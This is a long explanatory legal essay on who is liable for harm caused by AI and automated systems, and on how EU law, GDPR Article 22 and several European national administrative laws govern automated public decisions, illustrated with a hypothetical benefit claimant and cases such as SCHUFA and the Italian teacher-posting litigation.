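In 2020 Parliament still thought that it might be impossible to trace a harmful act to a particular human input. In 2017 it had treated this as a reason to consider creating a new kind of legal person. Now it proposed to hold liable those who create, maintain or control the risk, even if no one could trace the act to them. Operators of high-risk systems, whom it compared to car owners, would be strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, and would have to carry insurance. Other operators would be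 liable unless they proved that they had taken due care. Parliament rejected a publicly funded EU compensation scheme.

In *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020) argued that Parliament's refusal was a mistake, and asked when adapting old legal tools is better than making new law.

### A fund for victims or an empty shell

Supporters of legal personality for robots usually compare robots with companies. If investors put €50,000 into a haulage firm, the firm owns the money, and anyone its lorries injure can sue the firm without finding out which shareholder is to blame. An electronic person could work the same way. Suppose a delivery robot with a registered fund of €50,000 knocks down a cyclist. The manufacturer blames the retailer's maps, the retailer blames a software update, and the developer blames the data it bought. The cyclist could sue the robot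 and collect from the fund without having to work out which of them was at fault.

But if the cyclist's injuries cost €400,000 and only the robot is liable, the cyclist bears €350,000 of the loss, while the companies that decided how fast the robot should travel lose only what they paid in. Chesterman expects legal personality to create an incentive to shift risk onto electronic persons to limit liability in this way. Companies can be used to shift risk too, and the law tolerates this because limited liability encourages investment. Courts can sometimes disregard a company's separate personality when its owners abuse it, and could do the same with a robot. But Chesterman suggests that a system someone is manipulating to avoid liability may not deserve separate personality in the first place.

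A legal person can be liable for debts it has no money to pay. This happened with the International Tin Council, which governments had set up by treaty to support the price of tin. The Council ran out of funds in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors sued the member states, but the House of Lords held in 1989 that only the Council was liable, because it was a separate legal person. The governments eventually paid part of the money in a settlement.

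Legislators could require a fund large enough to cover the cyclist's whole claim. That would answer the objection, but such a fund is compulsory insurance, and drivers have long insured their cars without the cars being legal persons. Chesterman makes a similar point about paying victims from a central fund, where he says personality would be a mere formality. Legal personality also wouldn't make anyone more careful. A fine changes how a company behaves because its managers care about money, but it would change how a robot behaves only if someone had programmed it to take fines into account.

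In a 2024 case, a tribunal in British Columbia understood Air Canada to be suggesting that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly stated that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after they had travelled, and a customer, Jake Moffatt, had relied on this. The tribunal called the airline's suggestion "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

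The case for legal personhood would be stronger if a system had no owner, operator or maker within a court's reach, because there would be nobody else to sue. But the system would also need money that a court could seize. Shawn Bayern has argued that gaps in American business law already allow a company with no human members. Chesterman thinks this requires a somewhat tortured reading of the law. In 2022 Idaho passed a statute denying legal personhood to AI, and Utah did the same in 2024.

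### Who pays now

In the EU, the injured cyclist would first seek compensation from the manufacturer. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software not supplied commercially. Liability doesn't depend on fault, but the cyclist must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. In judging whether the robot was defective, a court can consider its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced by a later update if it controlled the update.

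Proof is difficult with a learned model, so the directive gives claimants some help. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

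The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination. It therefore works well for delivery robots but poorly for automated decisions, which seldom cause physical injury. Ana's €200 loss is purely financial, so she has no product liability claim. She can appeal to recover the benefit, seek damages from the office under national law, or claim compensation under the GDPR if the office's breach of data-protection rules caused her damage. Each of these actions is directed at the office, and none requires the program to be a legal person.

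The Commission had proposed a second law to cover some of the harm that product liability leaves out. Its AI Liability Directive of September 2022 would have helped people who had to prove fault, including against companies that only used an AI system. For example, a job applicant rejected by an employer's screening model on discriminatory grounds would have had to prove that the employer had breached a relevant duty of care, that the breach had probably influenced the model's output, and that the output had harmed her. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the output. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The proposal left out the strict liability that Parliament had wanted in 2020. The EESC's *Artificial intelligence liability directive* supported the plan but warned that companies and judges might interpret it in different ways.

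In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. The applicant must now rely on her own country's rules of proof and on anti-discrimination law, which already eases the burden of proof in some cases. She knows whom to sue, but because she can't see inside the model, she may be unable to show what the employer did wrong.

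## Which administrative decisions European states allow machines to make

European countries have different rules on whether a program may refuse a claim without an official's involvement. Germany's general rule allows it only if the law leaves the authority no choice. Sweden's has no such condition, and Spain's mostly concerns which office is in charge of the program. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) compared these and other systems and found none that puts machine-made decisions beyond judicial review, so the countries differ in what they allow before a case reaches court.

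### Germany's two tests

Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act has applied since January 2017. It allows automatic equipment to issue a decision entirely by itself if a legal provision permits this and there is "neither discretion nor a margin of assessment" (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). A margin of assessment is latitude in judging whether a vague statutory term fits the facts, and courts review that judgement only lightly. The textbook example is an examiner's mark. The vehicle registration rules give the permission that section 35a requires, so a car owner can register a car online without any official looking at the application.

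German law also covers facts that a form has no box for. An authority that automates its decisions must consider facts a party has stated if they matter to the individual case and the automated procedure would miss them. The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg (2021), a state parliament, copied this federal rule into its own procedure act. If Ana wrote on her form that her March pay included €300 in back pay, a program that reads only numbers would miss the sentence, so in practice somebody would have to read it.

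If Ana lived in Germany, a different test would apply, because housing benefit falls under the Social Code, which has its own procedural rules. These allow full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The tax code has nearly the same test, and a taxpayer can provide such a reason by writing in a free-text field on the return. Neither provision mentions discretion, and both depend on the facts of the individual case rather than on the kind of power being exercised, as section 35a does.

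The file-based test suits Ana better. Her refusal is a bound decision, so by the reasoning of section 35a no official needs to look at it, but a €300 gap between the form and the register is an obvious reason to involve one. The test's weakness is that a program usually decides whether such a reason exists. The tax code therefore requires tax offices to check some randomly selected returns as well, which gives them a chance of finding cases their filters miss.

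### Finland and case-by-case consideration

In 2019 Finland's Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman criticised the tax administration for making automated decisions without an adequate basis in law. The amending act that followed, *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023), took effect on 1 May 2023. An authority may now close a case without a person checking and approving the result if nothing in the case requires "case-by-case consideration", or if an official has already assessed the parts that do.

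The second route lets an office split a case between an officer and a program. An officer could find that Ana's circumstances amount to exceptional hardship and leave the program to calculate and send the payment. Finnish Customs does something similar with some corrections to customs declarations. An official assesses the points that require judgment and sends the customer a proposal. If the customer accepts it or lets the deadline pass, the system confirms it.

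The decision must also follow processing rules that the authority has drawn up in advance from the applicable law. According to a government presentation on the project portal Hankeikkuna (2023), a human must define these rules. That seems to rule out basing the decision on a learned model, and Finnish Customs reports that it uses no learning techniques.

In Finland, every automated decision must state that it is automated and tell the recipient where to find the implementation decision, the document by which the authority put the process into use. At Finnish Customs, these documents give the reasons for automating, describe the procedure and name whoever approved it. Under the Finnish rules, there should be a record of how the programmer interpreted "income" in Ana's case, with an official's name on it.

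Barring machines from decisions that need "case-by-case consideration" excludes more than barring them from discretionary decisions. It also covers cases where a fact is in doubt, so a Finnish office would have trouble arguing that the program could decide how to treat Ana's back pay merely because the income limit is fixed.

### Sweden and Spain

Section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, *Förvaltningslag* (Svensk författningssamling, 2017), allows a decision to be made by one official, by several together, "or automatically". The act, which took effect in July 2018, doesn't mention discretion or learned models, and agencies don't need a separate statute before automating decisions.

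The rest of the act still applies. The authority must investigate each case as far as its nature requires, normally has to show the party the material and invite comments, and must give reasons for any decision that affects someone's situation more than slightly. An authority will struggle to give reasons for finding no hardship if its program cannot weigh hardship. The Swedish limits on automation are therefore mostly practical, and an authority discovers them when it loses an appeal. The act also requires a record of who made each written decision, which suits decisions made by officials better than automated ones.

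Municipalities had to wait longer to automate decisions. The Local Government Act allowed a committee to delegate decisions only to its members and employees, which excluded computer programs. Parliament changed the act in 2022. The restriction on delegation had by then blocked municipal automation for four years, even though the country's general law permitted it.

Article 41 of Spain's Law 40/2015, as restated in a notice in the official gazette (BOE, 2023), defines automated action as any act that an authority carries out wholly by electronic means, within an administrative procedure, without a public employee intervening directly. Before using a system for such acts, the authority must name the body responsible for its specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control and, where appropriate, for auditing the system and its source code. It must also name the body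 held responsible if someone appeals.

Most Spanish automation has been routine work such as issuing receipts for filed documents, checking data in applications and publishing notices. Article 41 doesn't limit the kinds of decision that can be automated, so Spanish lawyers have argued about whether it covers discretionary ones. According to Ferrari Zumbini, some think it should cover only bound (non-discretionary) acts, and in 2021 the region of Aragon prohibited automation wherever a decision depends on subjective criteria. Under the national law, Ana could have learned which office had defined "income", but that office would not have been required to define it sensibly.

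### France and algorithms that revise their own rules

French law long prohibited administrative decisions that rested solely on automated profiling. A data-protection act of June 2018 allowed individual decisions based only on an algorithm, and a group of senators challenged it before the Constitutional Council, which reviews bills before they become law. They argued that an administration that relied on an algorithm alone would give up its power to assess cases. They thought it would also give up its power to make rules, because a self-learning program might apply rules that no authority had adopted.

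The Council upheld the provision on 12 June 2018 in decision 2018-765 DC. It reasoned that the act allowed the administration to assess a person's situation by algorithm only according to "rules and criteria defined in advance" by the body in charge of the processing, and that an authority that had written the criteria had not abandoned its power. The Council thus accepted that software alone can assess an individual's situation, which goes further than section 35a in Germany.

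Several conditions came with this. The authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that processes sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. It must disclose in the decision that it used an algorithm. If secrecy rules prevent it from disclosing how the algorithm works, it may not rely solely on that algorithm. A person who is refused can appeal to the administration, which must decide without relying solely on the algorithm. So a French office could not decide Ana's appeal just by running the same program over the same register.

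Because the authority must stay in control of the processing and explain it in detail, the Council also concluded that an algorithm cannot be the sole basis of a decision if it can revise the rules it applies "without the control and validation" of the responsible body. This does not ban all machine learning, though summaries often say it does. A model that an office trains once and then freezes falls outside the ban, and arguably also outside the one in the Court of Justice's later ruling on airline passenger data. A model that the office retrains every January also falls outside the Council's ban if an official tests and approves each new version. The duty to explain is harder to meet. The office would have to tell Ana, in detail and in terms she could follow, how the model had processed her case, which is difficult when her score of 0.74 comes from thousands of learned weights.

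### The Italian teachers

Italy had no statute of this kind when its courts faced the problem. A 2015 school reform created tens of thousands of permanent posts and led to a national round of hiring and transfers. The education ministry used a program to assign teachers to vacancies based on their scores and preferences. In theory, the posting of teachers seems suited to automation, and Patroni Griffi had named it among the clear candidates.

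The results surprised many of the teachers. Some with years of experience in upper secondary schools were sent to lower secondary schools in provinces far from home, while colleagues with lower scores got places the experienced teachers had wanted. This can happen without any error in calculation. Suppose a teacher in Naples has 60 points and another has 40, and both want to stay. The program fills posts in phases and handles the first teacher in an early phase, when the only vacancy is in Turin. A place in Naples opens in the next phase, and the second teacher gets it. The program has followed its instructions at every step, but an official looking at both files might have noticed that the teacher with more points had not been given priority.

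The regional administrative court for Lazio, which hears challenges to ministries in Rome, condemned the method in judgment 9224 of September 2018. It objected that the ministry had handed the whole procedure to an algorithm, with no official examining individual positions. In its view, no program, however precise, could replace a human official's inquiry and judgement. A teacher's rights to take part in the procedure, see the file and receive reasons all presuppose a human official. The court called the prospect of officials giving up control "Orwellian" and would allow computers only an auxiliary role.

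The Council of State took a different view in judgment 2270 of 8 April 2019, on a related group of teachers. It thought authorities should automate large, standardised procedures because automation is quick and prevents negligence and favouritism. The rule in the program is still a general administrative rule made by people, so the ordinary principles of administrative law apply to it. The authority must therefore balance the interests in advance, test the program and keep it up to date. The rule must provide a definite solution for every possible case, even improbable ones, because the computer has no discretion to fill gaps.

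The teachers still won, because nobody could explain how the program had assigned the places, and the Council held that this alone made the procedure defective. The Lazio court had also objected to the postings, but it would have objected even to a perfectly transparent program if that program decided alone.

Ferrari Zumbini credits judgment 2270 with opening discretionary procedures to algorithms. Its wording seems narrower, since it refers to procedures without discretionary assessment and places any discretion at the stage where the authority designs the tool. The Council of State clearly took that step in judgment 8472 of 13 December 2019, also about teachers, when it found no reason in principle to confine algorithms to non-discretionary decisions. It thought that those decisions are easier to automate, but that discretionary work, especially of a technical kind, can also benefit.

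In return the Council set out three principles, which it drew mainly from EU data-protection law:

- Knowability means that a person has a right to learn that an automated process is involved and to receive meaningful information about its logic. The Council added that the information must be comprehensible, so handing over source code is not enough.
- Non-exclusivity requires a human contribution in the process that can check, validate or contradict the automated result.
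- Non-discrimination obliges the authority to use suitable statistical methods and accurate data, and to correct whatever leads to discriminatory results, even when the program is transparent and a person has the last word.

The Council used the English phrase "human in the loop" for the second principle. Under Baum and Laux's definitions, the principle requires only a human on the loop, meaning an official who can only contradict a result that would otherwise take effect. The judgment leaves open whether Ana's refusal would have to wait for that official. But the Council did require that the decision remain attributable to the body that holds the power, and that this body verify that the outcome is logical and correct.

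Legislation has since adopted these principles. The public procurement code of 2023 lists all three for automated decisions in the life cycle of public contracts.

### What Article 14 of Law 132 added

In September 2025 Italy adopted Law 132, its general statute on artificial intelligence. Under Article 14, public authorities are to use AI to work faster and improve their services, and must make sure that people can know how it works and trace where it has been used. The article's second paragraph gives AI an "instrumental and supportive" role in official decisions, while a person keeps the power to decide and remains solely responsible for the outcome. Article 15 has separate rules for judges.

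Article 14 goes further than judgment 8472. The Council of State wanted a human contribution somewhere in the process, and a power to overrule the machine might have satisfied it. Article 14 leaves the decision itself to a person, so it seems to require human approval before a decision takes effect. It also doesn't distinguish between bound and discretionary decisions, so a learned model is not allowed to issue even the simplest permit by itself.

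Ferrari Zumbini concludes that the law effectively excludes fully automated acts by public authorities, though she adds that nobody yet knows how authorities will apply it. Her conclusion is too broad for ordinary software, because Law 132 takes its definition of AI from the AI Act. The income test that refused Ana is almost certainly outside that definition, and the teacher-assignment program probably was too, since it followed a fixed matching procedure. Article 14 might therefore not cover the case that gave Italy its principles, and the Council of State's judgments would still have to supply the rules.

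An Italian authority may let a crude program refuse claims if somebody can overrule it, but if it uses a more capable program, a person must decide every claim. This difference is a little odd because, although the crude program is easier to check, a refusal based on simple arithmetic with the wrong figure harms the claimant just as much.

### Judgement inside bound decisions

Section 35a and similar rules are based on the assumption that discretionary decisions need judgement but bound ones do not. The dispute over Ana's arrears shows why bound decisions may need it too.

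Under German trade law, the authority must ban a trader if the facts show the trader to be "unreliable". It has no discretion once unreliability is established, and no margin of assessment, because the courts fully review how it applies the term. Section 35a would therefore allow a program to ban a restaurant owner from trading, provided a regulation permitted it. Permission to put two café tables on the pavement is usually discretionary, so under the same section no program may grant it alone, although most people would probably automate that decision first. The requirement of legal authorisation still protects the restaurant owner, because a legislator would have to think about unreliability before handing it to software.

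The second half of the assumption fails because an authority can exercise discretion in advance and leave only arithmetic for later. Ferrari Zumbini illustrates this with hospital waiting lists. Suppose a hospital gives patients five points for each grade of severity and one for each month they have waited. A patient at grade three who has waited two months gets 17 points, while a patient at grade two who has waited eight months gets 18 and goes first. If the hospital raises the weight for severity to seven, the scores become 23 and 22, and the order is reversed. The hospital exercises discretion only when it chooses the weight, so ranking the two patients requires none.

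Lawyers disagree about whether this is an improvement. In *The transition towards a model of administrative decision based on algorithms*, Primerano (2026) mostly welcomes it. An authority that fixes its choices beforehand binds itself to them, so people can predict what it will do and a court can check whether it followed its own rule. Few caseworkers could explain as clearly how they balance severity against waiting time.

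Ferrari Zumbini worries more about who decides how much weight each goal gets. In her example, a town hires a company to redesign its bus routes. The software can minimise travel time, minimise cost or cover as many streets as possible, and each goal produces a different map. One map moves a stop 900 metres, which may help the network but make life difficult for the people who used that stop. If the company delivers a single plan, its technicians have already made a political choice, possibly without noticing. She suggests asking for several plans with different weights, so that the council can choose among them.

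Both describe real effects, and which effect dominates depends largely on procedure. Weights are better than the unspoken habits of twenty caseworkers if a council has debated and published them, but worse if a contractor has left them at their default values. Even well-chosen weights can fetter discretion if they allow no exceptions.

These statutes also share a gap, because they regulate the final decision, while learned models mostly work earlier in the procedure. Ana's error score only picks claims for inspection, so Section 35a doesn't apply to it. The Finnish government presentation states explicitly that the new chapter doesn't cover assistive automation or the other stages of a case. An office could comply with every rule described so far and still send its inspectors mainly to people with irregular pay.

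The distinction between bound and discretionary decisions is still a useful first filter, because a grant of discretion is a fair sign that the legislature wanted somebody to choose. Used as the only test, it would let machines make some decisions that need a person and bar them from making others that don't. Finland's test, whether the individual case contains anything that needs weighing, comes closer to identifying which decisions need a person.

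### Human, automated or hybrid

Ferrari Zumbini proposes that officials classify decisions as human, automated or hybrid, according to who or what makes them, in addition to the old division into bound and discretionary. Each of the three groups could contain both bound and discretionary decisions. A speeding fine that a camera system handles from start to finish is automated and bound. A social benefit that an official grants after seeing an AI-generated score is hybrid and partly discretionary. Officials still make some bound decisions entirely themselves, often because their office has no money for software.

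Decisions are sorted this way so that each type can have different safeguards. Human decisions would keep the existing rules. Automated decisions would need more protection, with open code, rigorous testing and strict limits on use beforehand, and easy appeals and regular reviews of the results afterwards. For hybrid decisions, the notice should state which steps the software took and who was responsible for each.

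The proposal describes current practice better than two categories can, but its hybrid category is very broad. It includes both an officer who reads Ana's payslips before looking at the score and one who confirms 300 refusals a day without opening a file. Baum and Laux, who use "hybrid" in a narrower sense, distinguish these cases. Under the proposal, an authority could avoid the strict rules for automated decisions by adding a nominal confirmation, because its decisions would then fall under the milder rules for hybrid ones.

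Ferrari Zumbini suggests that an official who departs from the algorithm's result should explain why, whereas an official who agrees can simply cite the algorithm's criteria. That seems reasonable for a single file, but over a year of files, officials with a backlog will agree more often because agreeing takes less work. Asking officials to write a sentence of their own in both cases would take more time but remove the incentive to agree.

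### Programs that may grant but not refuse

Another approach lets a program approve applications on its own but sends all other cases to a person. The reason is that a mistaken refusal hurts an applicant who may not know how to contest it, while a correct approval leaves the applicant with nothing to complain about.

Finnish Customs issued around 13.7 million decisions in 2024, and software made about 13.4 million of them, or 98%, without an official. Customs automates a decision only when the customer gets what they asked for, with narrow exceptions such as declarations that lapse because the customer did nothing. If it intends to reject a declaration, it hears the customer and an official decides. It never automates sanctions, and it has officials handle some cases that could be automated, chosen partly at random, to check quality.

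Procedural law makes approvals easier to automate. Under the Finnish act (Finlex, *Administrative law*, 2003), an authority need not hear a party before accepting a claim that concerns nobody else. The 2023 chapter removes the right to demand a correction when the program has granted such a claim. Since 2024, Finnish Customs has also been allowed to approve some requests for review automatically, although a person must generally handle them.

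Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 requires travellers who do not need a visa, such as American or Japanese tourists, to obtain an authorisation through the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) before they travel. The central system compares each application with EU and Interpol databases, a watchlist and a set of screening rules. If it finds no match, it issues the authorisation automatically, normally within minutes.

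A match (a "hit" in the regulation) stops the automatic process. Staff of the ETIAS Central Unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, first check whether the data refer to the applicant. If they don't, and there is no other hit, the system issues the authorisation. If the hit stands or doubt remains, the application goes to the national unit of a member state, where an official assesses it and may ask for documents or an interview. Only the national unit can refuse an application. Under the regulation, it must assess the risk individually in every case and may not decide automatically because of a hit on the risk indicators.

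The software still has influence through those indicators. They combine features such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation to describe groups statistically associated with overstaying or other risks. A student from one city may get her authorisation within minutes, while a student from another waits days and answers questions about her income. Although both may eventually travel, the rules determined which of them had to justify herself, much as Ana's error score did, and the person who opens the second file knows that the system has flagged it.

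The method doesn't work everywhere. Sometimes approving one person's application means refusing another's, as with the teachers, where a place in Naples could go to only one of them. For this reason, the Finnish exemption for granted claims excludes cases that concern another party. The method also doesn't suit speeding fines, because they don't involve an application. Partial approvals are a problem too, because an office that grants €150 of a €200 claim has refused €50.

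Mistaken approvals can also do harm later. If a program pays Ana by error and the office asks for the money back a year later, she may be worse off than if it had refused her in April. Swedish law gives some protection by letting an authority change a favourable decision to the person's disadvantage only if the decision itself or its legal basis allowed for that, if urgent safety reasons require it, or if the person supplied wrong or misleading information. Such a rule makes the office bear the cost of its software's mistaken payments, which gives it a reason to test the program properly. Mistaken approvals are less of a risk for a border authority, since an ETIAS authorisation doesn't guarantee entry and a guard can still turn the traveller away.

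In Ana's office, the program would pay every claimant whose form and register entry both show an income below €1,400, and an officer would handle the other claims. Ana would wait longer than her neighbours, but an officer would ask her about the €300.

The EU has postponed ETIAS several times, and in 2025 it set the launch for the last quarter of 2026. For at least six months after the launch, travellers without an authorisation will still be able to enter if they meet the other conditions. The Commission expected the system to approve more than 95% of applications automatically, but a full year of figures to test that is still some way off.

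## The EU rule against solely automated decisions

The national rules on automated decisions in Germany, Finland, France and Sweden all operate under Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. The three exceptions cover contracts, decisions that a law authorises and explicit consent. In the regulation, the person is the "data subject", and whoever determines why and how to process the data is the "controller". The GDPR applies directly in every member state, so Ana's benefits office has to comply with Article 22 as well as its own country's procedure act.

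### From the French act of 1978 to the GDPR

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the rule to France's data protection act of 6 January 1978, which followed a public outcry over a government plan to link official files on the whole population. Under the act, a judge who had to assess someone's behaviour could not base the ruling even partly on an automated profile of that person's character. Authorities and companies could use such a profile, as long as it was not the sole basis for the decision.

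Article 15 of the EU's data protection directive of 24 October 1995 extended the idea to all member states. It covered decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate a person, for example their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. In 1992, during negotiations on the directive, the Commission said it feared that a computer's result would look objective and incontrovertible, and that an official would give it too much weight and so abdicate responsibility. But the directive applied only where the machine decided by itself, so it did not cover an official who followed the machine's result, and Article 22 of the GDPR has the same gap.

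Member states put the directive into national law in different ways. Italy's privacy act of 1996 forbade courts and authorities to base an assessment of human behaviour solely on an automated profile. The UK's 1998 act instead let people write to a company or authority and demand that it make no solely automated decisions about them. Anyone who didn't know about this right, or didn't write in time, had little protection before a decision was made.

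The GDPR, adopted on 27 April 2016 and applicable since 25 May 2018, added the exception for consent, an express right to human intervention and a stricter rule for sensitive data. It also widened the rule, so that profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, is now only one example of the processing covered. Comparing Ana's €1,450 with the €1,400 limit doesn't evaluate her character, so the 1995 directive probably didn't cover it, but Article 22 does. Recital 71, which explains the article, still refers to decisions "evaluating personal aspects", so a lawyer could argue that plain arithmetic isn't covered. The data protection authorities disagree, and their guidelines give speeding fines based only on camera evidence as an example of automated decisions without profiling.

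### When the rule applies

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the article applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it produces legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.

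The GDPR doesn't define "decision". The Court concluded from recital 71, under which a decision "may include a measure", that the word can cover many kinds of act. An office therefore can't avoid the rule by calling a refusal a status update.

A legal effect changes someone's rights or legal position. The authorities' guidelines mention the denial of housing benefit, which is almost exactly what happened to Ana. The effect doesn't have to be harmful. If the program grants her neighbour's claim with nobody looking at it, that is also a solely automated decision with a legal effect, and the office needs an exception for it. Some countries let programs approve claims but not refuse them, which is sensible, but the text of Article 22 doesn't distinguish between approvals and refusals.

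Similarly significant effects are harder to identify. Recital 71 gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. The guidelines suggest asking whether the decision seriously affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its effect lasts, and whether the decision excludes the person from something. Rijo notes that most targeted advertising doesn't have such a significant effect. It could if a company kept showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone it knew to be in debt.

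Ana's error score of 0.74 is a borderline case. If the score only sends her file to inspectors, she may have to answer some questions, which probably isn't a significant enough effect for the rule to apply. If the office suspends payments to everyone above 0.70 until an inspector is free, she could go two months without €400, and the score alone would have caused that.

Article 22 protects only human beings. If a program refuses a company a terrace permit for its café, the company has no claim under the article, although a sole trader in the same position would have one.

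### A prohibition or a right to object

Article 22 is worded as a "right", and a right is often something a person has to claim. The Norwegian lawyer Luca Tosoni argued in 2021 that the article only lets people object to an automated decision. The wording gives him some support. The GDPR's drafters wrote that processing "shall be prohibited" where they wanted a ban, as with health data, and the parallel directive for the police also uses "prohibited" for automated decisions.

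But Tosoni's reading makes the exceptions hard to explain. Under Article 22(3), a person who has consented to an automated decision can still demand human intervention and contest the result. If people outside the exceptions could also only demand human intervention, they would have almost the same protection as people within them, and there would be little reason to list exceptions.

The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that the EDPB replaced, therefore interpreted the article as a prohibition in its 2017 guidelines, revised in 2018. The CJEU agreed in *SCHUFA*, calling the article "a prohibition in principle" and holding that it can be infringed even if the person affected does not invoke it.

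The difference between a right to object and a prohibition matters most to people who don't know that a program decided their case. Ana received a template with the words "income above limit", and she could not tell from it that no officer had read her form. Under a right to object, the office would be complying with the rule until she found out and objected. Under a prohibition, the office must be covered by an exception before it runs the program, and a data protection authority can fine a company that has none, even if nobody affected has complained. The maximum fine is €20 million or, for a business, 4% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

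### What makes human involvement more than token

The meaning of "solely" matters because almost any organisation can add a person to approve automated decisions. The Working Party's guidelines require oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. A controller can't avoid Article 22 by inventing a human role. If staff routinely apply a profile without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The guidelines also advise controllers to record what people do in the process and at what stage.

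A reviewer can meet some of these requirements but not others. An officer with full power to overturn refusals lacks the necessary data if the screen shows only "income above limit" and a confirm button. A trainee may be able to read Ana's payslips but have no authority to depart from the result without asking a busy manager. An officer who has both the data and the authority, but confirms 300 refusals in an eight-hour day, has 96 seconds for each, which might be enough to notice a missing signature but not to ask about back pay.

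The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test in April 2023 to drivers whom Uber had permanently removed from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said a specialist team had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown this review to be much more than symbolic. Nobody had spoken to the drivers before removing them, and Uber had given too little evidence of the reviewers' qualifications or how they reached their conclusions. In practice, a company that relies on human review must be able to prove that it took place.

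If staff rarely disagree with the system, that is a good reason to look at what they actually do, though it doesn't settle whether anyone weighed the outcome. An officer who never overturns a refusal may be approving the system's decisions without review. But a careful officer would also agree with the system nearly every time if it applies a clear rule to clean data.

### Contracts, consent and sensitive data

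The contract exception applies if the automated decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person. The guidelines interpret "necessary" narrowly, so if an effective and less intrusive method exists, the controller must use it. They accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to remove the irrelevant ones, though an employer with 300 could read them.

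Consent must be explicit and, like any consent under the GDPR, freely given. Public authorities can therefore rarely rely on it. If the benefits office made Ana tick a box agreeing to an automated decision before it would accept her claim, she could hardly refuse, because no other office pays rent support.

A controller that relies on either exception must let the person affected obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards apply after the program has decided, so nobody has to approve the decision first, and a person steps in later only if the applicant knows about this right and asks. The GDPR also requires controllers to give people meaningful information about the logic involved, a requirement that the CJEU explained in case C-203/22 in 2025.

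Recital 71 adds that such decisions should not concern a child. The article does not include this restriction. Under the guidelines, the recital is strong advice against automating significant decisions about children, except where necessary to protect the child's welfare.

Article 22 further restricts the use of what the GDPR calls special categories of data, which include data on health, ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and trade union membership. A solely automated decision may use such data only with the person's explicit consent, or where EU or national law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. The controller must also have suitable safeguards, and still needs one of the three ordinary exceptions.

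This restriction can apply to data that reveal sensitive facts only indirectly. In 2022, in a Lithuanian case about officials' published declarations of interests, the CJEU held that such data count as sensitive. There, a partner's name could reveal someone's sexual orientation. Similarly, if the benefits office starts reading payslips automatically, a €14 deduction for union dues on Ana's payslip would reveal that she belongs to a union. A learned model that uses the deduction as a predictor could therefore breach the rule even if no developer thought about trade unions.

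### SCHUFA and the score that decides

SCHUFA sells German banks, landlords and shops estimates of how likely a person is to pay. A woman identified in the judgment as OQ applied for a loan, and the lender refused after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

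OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else then "draws strongly" on it.

An invented case shows why the answer isn't obvious. A bank's policy is to refuse anyone with a score below 90, and last year it refused 970 of the 1,000 applicants in that range. Marta, who moved house in January, applies for a €5,000 loan. The agency gives her 87, meaning an estimated 87% chance that she will repay, and the bank refuses. A month earlier, the agency had changed its model to count recent moves more heavily. Under the old weights, she would have scored 92. The bank had changed nothing, so she lost the loan because of the agency's adjustment.

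The bank also influenced the outcome by choosing the threshold. With a threshold of 85, Marta would have received her €5,000. But if the law counted only the bank's refusal as a decision, she could ask only the bank how it was made. The bank knows that her score was 87 but doesn't know about the weight given to house moves. The agency does know, but it could reply that it hadn't made a decision.

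The CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023 that the score itself was a decision (see *To Score Is to Decide*, Verfassungsblog, 2023). It held that "decision" was broad enough to include the result of a calculation, that SCHUFA's scoring was plainly profiling, and that the effect was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refused loans in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court also relied on the purpose of Article 22, reasoning that if the score counted only as preparation, two companies could avoid the article by splitting one decision between them, and OQ would be unable to get an explanation from either.

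The ruling depends on how the recipient uses the score. A second bank might ask Marta for payslips, interview her, and lend to 450 of every 1,000 applicants below 90. The score would then not have the "determining role" that the Court described, and the same calculation by the same agency might not be a decision. The Court set no percentage threshold. An agency therefore has to know how its customers use its scores before it can tell which rules apply to it, and the easiest way to find out is probably to write the permitted use into the sales contract.

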